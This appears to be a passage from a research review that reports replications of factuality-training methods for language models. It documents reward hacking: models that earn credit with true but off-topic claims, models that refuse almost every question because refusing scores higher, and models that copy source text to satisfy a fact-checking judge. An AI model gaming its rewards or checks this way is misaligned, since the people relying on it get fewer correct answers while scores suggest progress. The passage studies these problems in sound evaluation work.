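FLAME's factuality gain reproduced at about half its published size. The method changes both stages of training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then DPO. Amatya and colleagues retrained the original 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores after each stage show where the gain came from:

| Biography FActScore | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
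|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, published | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| FLAME, published | 49.5 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training, repeated | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| FLAME, repeated | 54.6 | 54.2 |

DPO lowered the score every time, but FLAME's version lowered it less. FLAME's lead over a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no DPO was 3.2 points in the original paper but only 0.3 in the re-test. The re-test also did not reproduce the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. FLAME's developers had not released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 that judged helpfulness, so the re-test used substitutes, which may explain part of the difference.

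FactAlign gave mixed results. Amatya and colleagues compared the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that FactAlign's developers had trained and released with the original model on 190 LongFact prompts. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). Supported claims per response rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so the model became more accurate by the judge's standard. The gain was similar, at 3.1 points, with a second evidence source, an index of Wikipedia from 2021.

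Retraining Gemma-2B with FactAlign's method, but without the general-purpose preference data FactAlign also used, lowered the model's score. In FactAlign's own experiments, the method also failed to improve the model without that data (61.7 before, 61.3 after). The large published gain therefore seems to depend on more than the factuality labels.

Amatya and colleagues re-tested only part of FAITH because the training data for its final retrieval stage was unavailable when they ran their experiments. The original FAITH paper reported a gain of about ten points for the full system. Amatya and colleagues had written to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released code, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. The developers supplied the missing data and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files.

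### The common benchmark

For the second test, Amatya and colleagues trained each method as a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. VeriScore checked the long answers, which were biographies and responses to the 253 factual requests in Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

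| Model | Precision, biographies | F1@20 with relevance filter, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.618 | 0.416 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.621 | 0.424 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.326 | 0.598 | 0.435 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.291 | 0.582 | 0.403 |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.624 | 0.231 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.170 |

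With the relevance filter, a supported claim counts only if a language model also rates it as relevant to the prompt. Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, and both appeared with this filter. One was FAITH's precision on biographies, which came from answers of about one word. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1, which was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23, the median number of claims after FactGRPO's answers were added to the pool of responses.

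The models differed much more in how often they answered SimpleQA questions than in how many they got right. Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model got 34 right and 154 wrong, and declined the rest. FactGRPO got 52 right but 534 wrong. FAITH, which never declined, got 49 right and 951 wrong.

### Credit for true but off-topic claims

The reward for Chen and colleagues' main model combines precision with a small bonus for relevance:

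reward = S/(T + 1) + 0.1 × B

S is the number of supported claims out of T total, and B is 1 if a language model prefers the response to a reference response. The first term already favors longer answers slightly, because one supported claim out of one earns 0.50, while twenty out of twenty earn 0.95.

The term does not distinguish relevant claims from irrelevant ones, so the "biography" of Diego Suarez that described garden designers in general earned 0.93. An average biography by the untrained model has 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, which earns 0.42, or 0.52 with the full relevance bonus. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an answer about garden designers could easily score higher than a real attempt at the biography.

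The Suarez answer came from the first run, which did not include the relevance term in the reward. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term, but it added only about 0.03 to the average reward. The reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the new model's biographies contained at least one such claim.

Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their results show that the reward has this weakness, but they are weak evidence that training exploited it. FactGRPO had the lowest share of biographies with irrelevant claims among the methods that wrote long answers, where the share ranged from 36% to 46%. About 89% of the supported claims in its biographies were relevant, compared with 88% for the untrained model, but on Alpaca-Fact this figure fell from 80% to 75%. Chen and colleagues' experiments, which ran about ten times as long,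 are better evidence of exploitation, because a GPT judge rated the answers worse when the reward left out relevance.

### A higher score from refusing

*KnowRL* (2025) describes a reward for models that reason before answering a short question. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. The reward also includes a point for correct format and partial credit for supported facts in the reasoning behind a wrong answer. Leaving those aside, a model with probability p of being right can expect this from an attempt:

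2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

A refusal always earns 1 point, so refusing scores higher on average whenever p, the probability that an attempt is correct, is below two thirds. On SimpleQA, where the starting model gets about 2% of its attempts right, an attempt earns about −0.94 points on average.

KnowRL's published metric divides correct answers by attempted questions, leaving refusals out. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model and its starting model on 500 SimpleQA questions:

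| | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 (10.2%) | 465 (93.0%) |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Correct / attempted | 9/449 = 2.00% | 2/35 = 5.71% |
| Correct / all questions | 9/500 = 1.8% | 2/500 = 0.4% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The new score is also based on so few answers that one fewer correct answer would have made it 2.9%, and one more would have made it 8.6%.

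Whether the model improved depends on how much better a refusal is than a wrong answer. SimpleQA's main score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages at the bottom of the table, falls from 1.9 to 0.7. But if a wrong answer loses one point and a refusal loses none, the total rises from −431 to −31. KnowRL is much safer for someone who would have believed those wrong answers, but it hasn't gained knowledge. It now answers only 7% of all questions, which accuracy on attempted questions doesn't measure.

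When Amatya and colleagues trained their own models with the same reward, it didn't always lead to refusals. The model refused only about 0.2% of questions when they used the paper's learning rate and did supervised fine-tuning first. Four other runs skipped the fine-tuning or used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times higher, and all four ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions.

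Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure offers one explanation. The preliminary stage made refusals rare, so training had few to reinforce. But starting with few refusals didn't always keep them rare. In one run with the higher learning rate, refusals averaged 0.9% over the first fifth of training and 98.4% over the last fifth, so an early check would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also found that the released code removed a formatting tag before the judge read the reasoning, so the judge extracted 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. Fixing this error restored the factuality signal but didn't stop the refusals.

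### Answers of three words

*FAITH* (2026) estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and writes that estimate into the prompt. It then trains the model using PPO, with rewards from −2 to +2 that depend on the estimate. The model's biographies were already three words long after supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, and PPO did not change their length. The model therefore did not learn to give short answers by exploiting a judge during reinforcement learning.

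Answers with few or no claims distort the metrics. FAITH has the highest biography precision in the benchmark, although its responses contain only 0.6 claims on average. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues score those answers as zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 0.101. Excluding them would raise its precision to 0.781. The untrained model's precision is 0.618 when answers without claims are scored as zero.

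FAITH's own experiments used only short questions, so long answers are a harsh test. Amatya and colleagues consider the test fair because the FAITH paper presents the method as a general way to improve factuality. KnowRL has a similar problem with long answers because its factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and an open-ended question doesn't provide one.

### Effects of the choice of measurement

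Amatya and colleagues rescored the same answers in several ways and found that this often changed the scores more than training had:

| Change in measurement | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims as supported | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact for methods that write long answers |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | The untrained model's precision falls from 0.351 to 0.140 |
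| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Grade TruthfulQA with GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the labels change, and the untrained model's accuracy rises from 0.416 to 0.466 |

Because K is a median across the models compared, adding several models that give one-word answers lowers it, which raises every other model's recall.

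A change that affects all models equally matters little for judging whether training helped. In the first run, without the relevance filter, FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model stayed between 0.016 and 0.032 as K rose from 5 to 29, although both scores fell by more than 0.1. The large losses on TruthfulQA also remained with either grader.

The evidence source and the relevance filter are more troubling because they changed how the models ranked. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's with web evidence (0.342 against 0.351) but significantly above it with Wikipedia. Adding the relevance filter to web evidence also put FactGRPO ahead (0.301 against 0.283). The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages supported, so a model can score higher when Wikipedia is the evidence by keeping to facts an encyclopedia would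 include. Something similar may explain why FActScore and the crowd workers disagreed about FactTune's medical answers.

Repeating the same measurement adds noise. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. For FactAlign, they scored one model twice on 64 prompts and got averages 1.5 points apart, more than half the gain they were trying to measure. They therefore scored the trained and untrained models together, with the same judge and search index, and compared them prompt by prompt.

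### How much the retraining can prove

The common benchmark shows that these five methods did little for one small model with limited training. It is much weaker evidence about the original models. Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated only an adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. FLAME's main idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers to factual questions, but in the common benchmark those answers came from the older Llama-2-70B.

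The training rewards barely rose either. FactGRPO's average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps of the first run and 0.718 over the last 80. When each model's answers were also scored with the reward used to train it, FLAME did worse than the untrained model, KnowRL's change was too small to distinguish from chance, and FactAlign improved slightly. FactGRPO scored far higher than the others, but only because they didn't use the answer format its reward requires.

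In most of these runs the proxy score hardly changed, so the lack of improvement is not evidence that the models exploited their judges. The reinforcement learning or preference training was more likely too weak to change the models. On the short questions, this final stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Most of the damage to KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH was already present after supervised fine-tuning. For example, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.236 after that stage and 0.231 at the end.

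Amatya and colleagues avoided the problem of a smaller training budget by testing the models that the developers of two methods, FactAlign and KnowRL, had released. FactAlign's model showed a modest but real gain by the judge's standard, while KnowRL's had a higher score because it refused most questions.

### Copying from source documents

Models that answer from supplied documents can raise their factuality scores by copying text, because a copied sentence nearly always agrees with its source, even if it doesn't answer the question.

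In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models of this kind with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO. The rewards were easily computed measures of wording, such as overlap between the answer and the documents, chosen to approximate what factuality judges check. Many of the trained models learned to copy long passages. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, models from the main training setup averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. These figures count only answers that a model stated itself. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). When a model gave its answer before it began copying, the copying usually added clutter but left the answer intact.

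RAGAS Faithfulness, a popular judge that needs no reference answer, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Comparing average scores would therefore leave out far more of the trained models' answers.

In a controlled comparison with six random seeds, adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common safeguard, raised the copying rate to 0.99. The rate was 0.27 when the researchers only cleaned the text.

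Nagori's rewards only imitated the judges' criteria, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge itself provides the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran that test. Their training judge was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for fact-checking, and the reward was the share of sentences that it considered supported by the documents. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, then

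reward = a + ρ(c − a)

where c is the share of copied sentences that the judge accepts and a is the share for sentences the model wrote itself. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need answers of several sentences, c was 0.958 and a was 0.847. Copying 80% of sentences instead of 20% would raise the reward from 0.87 to 0.94, even if the model's own sentences became no more accurate.

Training produced this behavior, and the usual penalties replaced it with others:

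| Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The values in the last column, which come from string matching, not a judge, fell each time the reward rose. With the penalty for copying, the model also wrote many empty sentences that the judge could accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

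Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the documents supported it, the model had copied less than half of it, and the question alone was not enough to support it. They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% according to Gemma-4-31B, a held-out judge from another model family. According to a second held-out judge, the number of the models' own supported sentences per answer rose by 46%.

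They also asked people to check answers to 250 questions by one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a drop of 8.4 points. Gemma's figure for the same model and question set fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, or 10.5 points, so the drop people found was about four fifths as large. The comparison is approximate because Gemma judged answers to all 1,000 questions in the set. In a blind comparison of whole answers, people preferred the trained model's in 22 of 75 cases and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The new reward never rewards declining to answer, so the trained models refused less often even when the documents didn't contain the answer.

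*GRACE* (2026) reports another gain that held up with a judge from a different family. Its developers trained Qwen3 models to answer questions about supplied text. They first rewarded only the match with the correct answer, then added a reward for reasoning steps that were faithful to the text. A model that had itself started as Qwen3 provided the second reward. Two other judges measured how faithful the reasoning was:

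| Model size (parameters) | Qwen judge, without → with added reward | Gemma judge, without → with added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.6 → 74.6 | 64.8 → 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.7 → 78.7 | 75.6 → 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 76.1 → 79.1 | 77.5 → 79.8 |

The gain was slightly smaller with the Gemma judge at every model size, which may be because a little of it came from errors that Qwen models share. For the two larger models, the match with the correct answers, which doesn't depend on either judge, also improved by 0.4 to 3.3 points.
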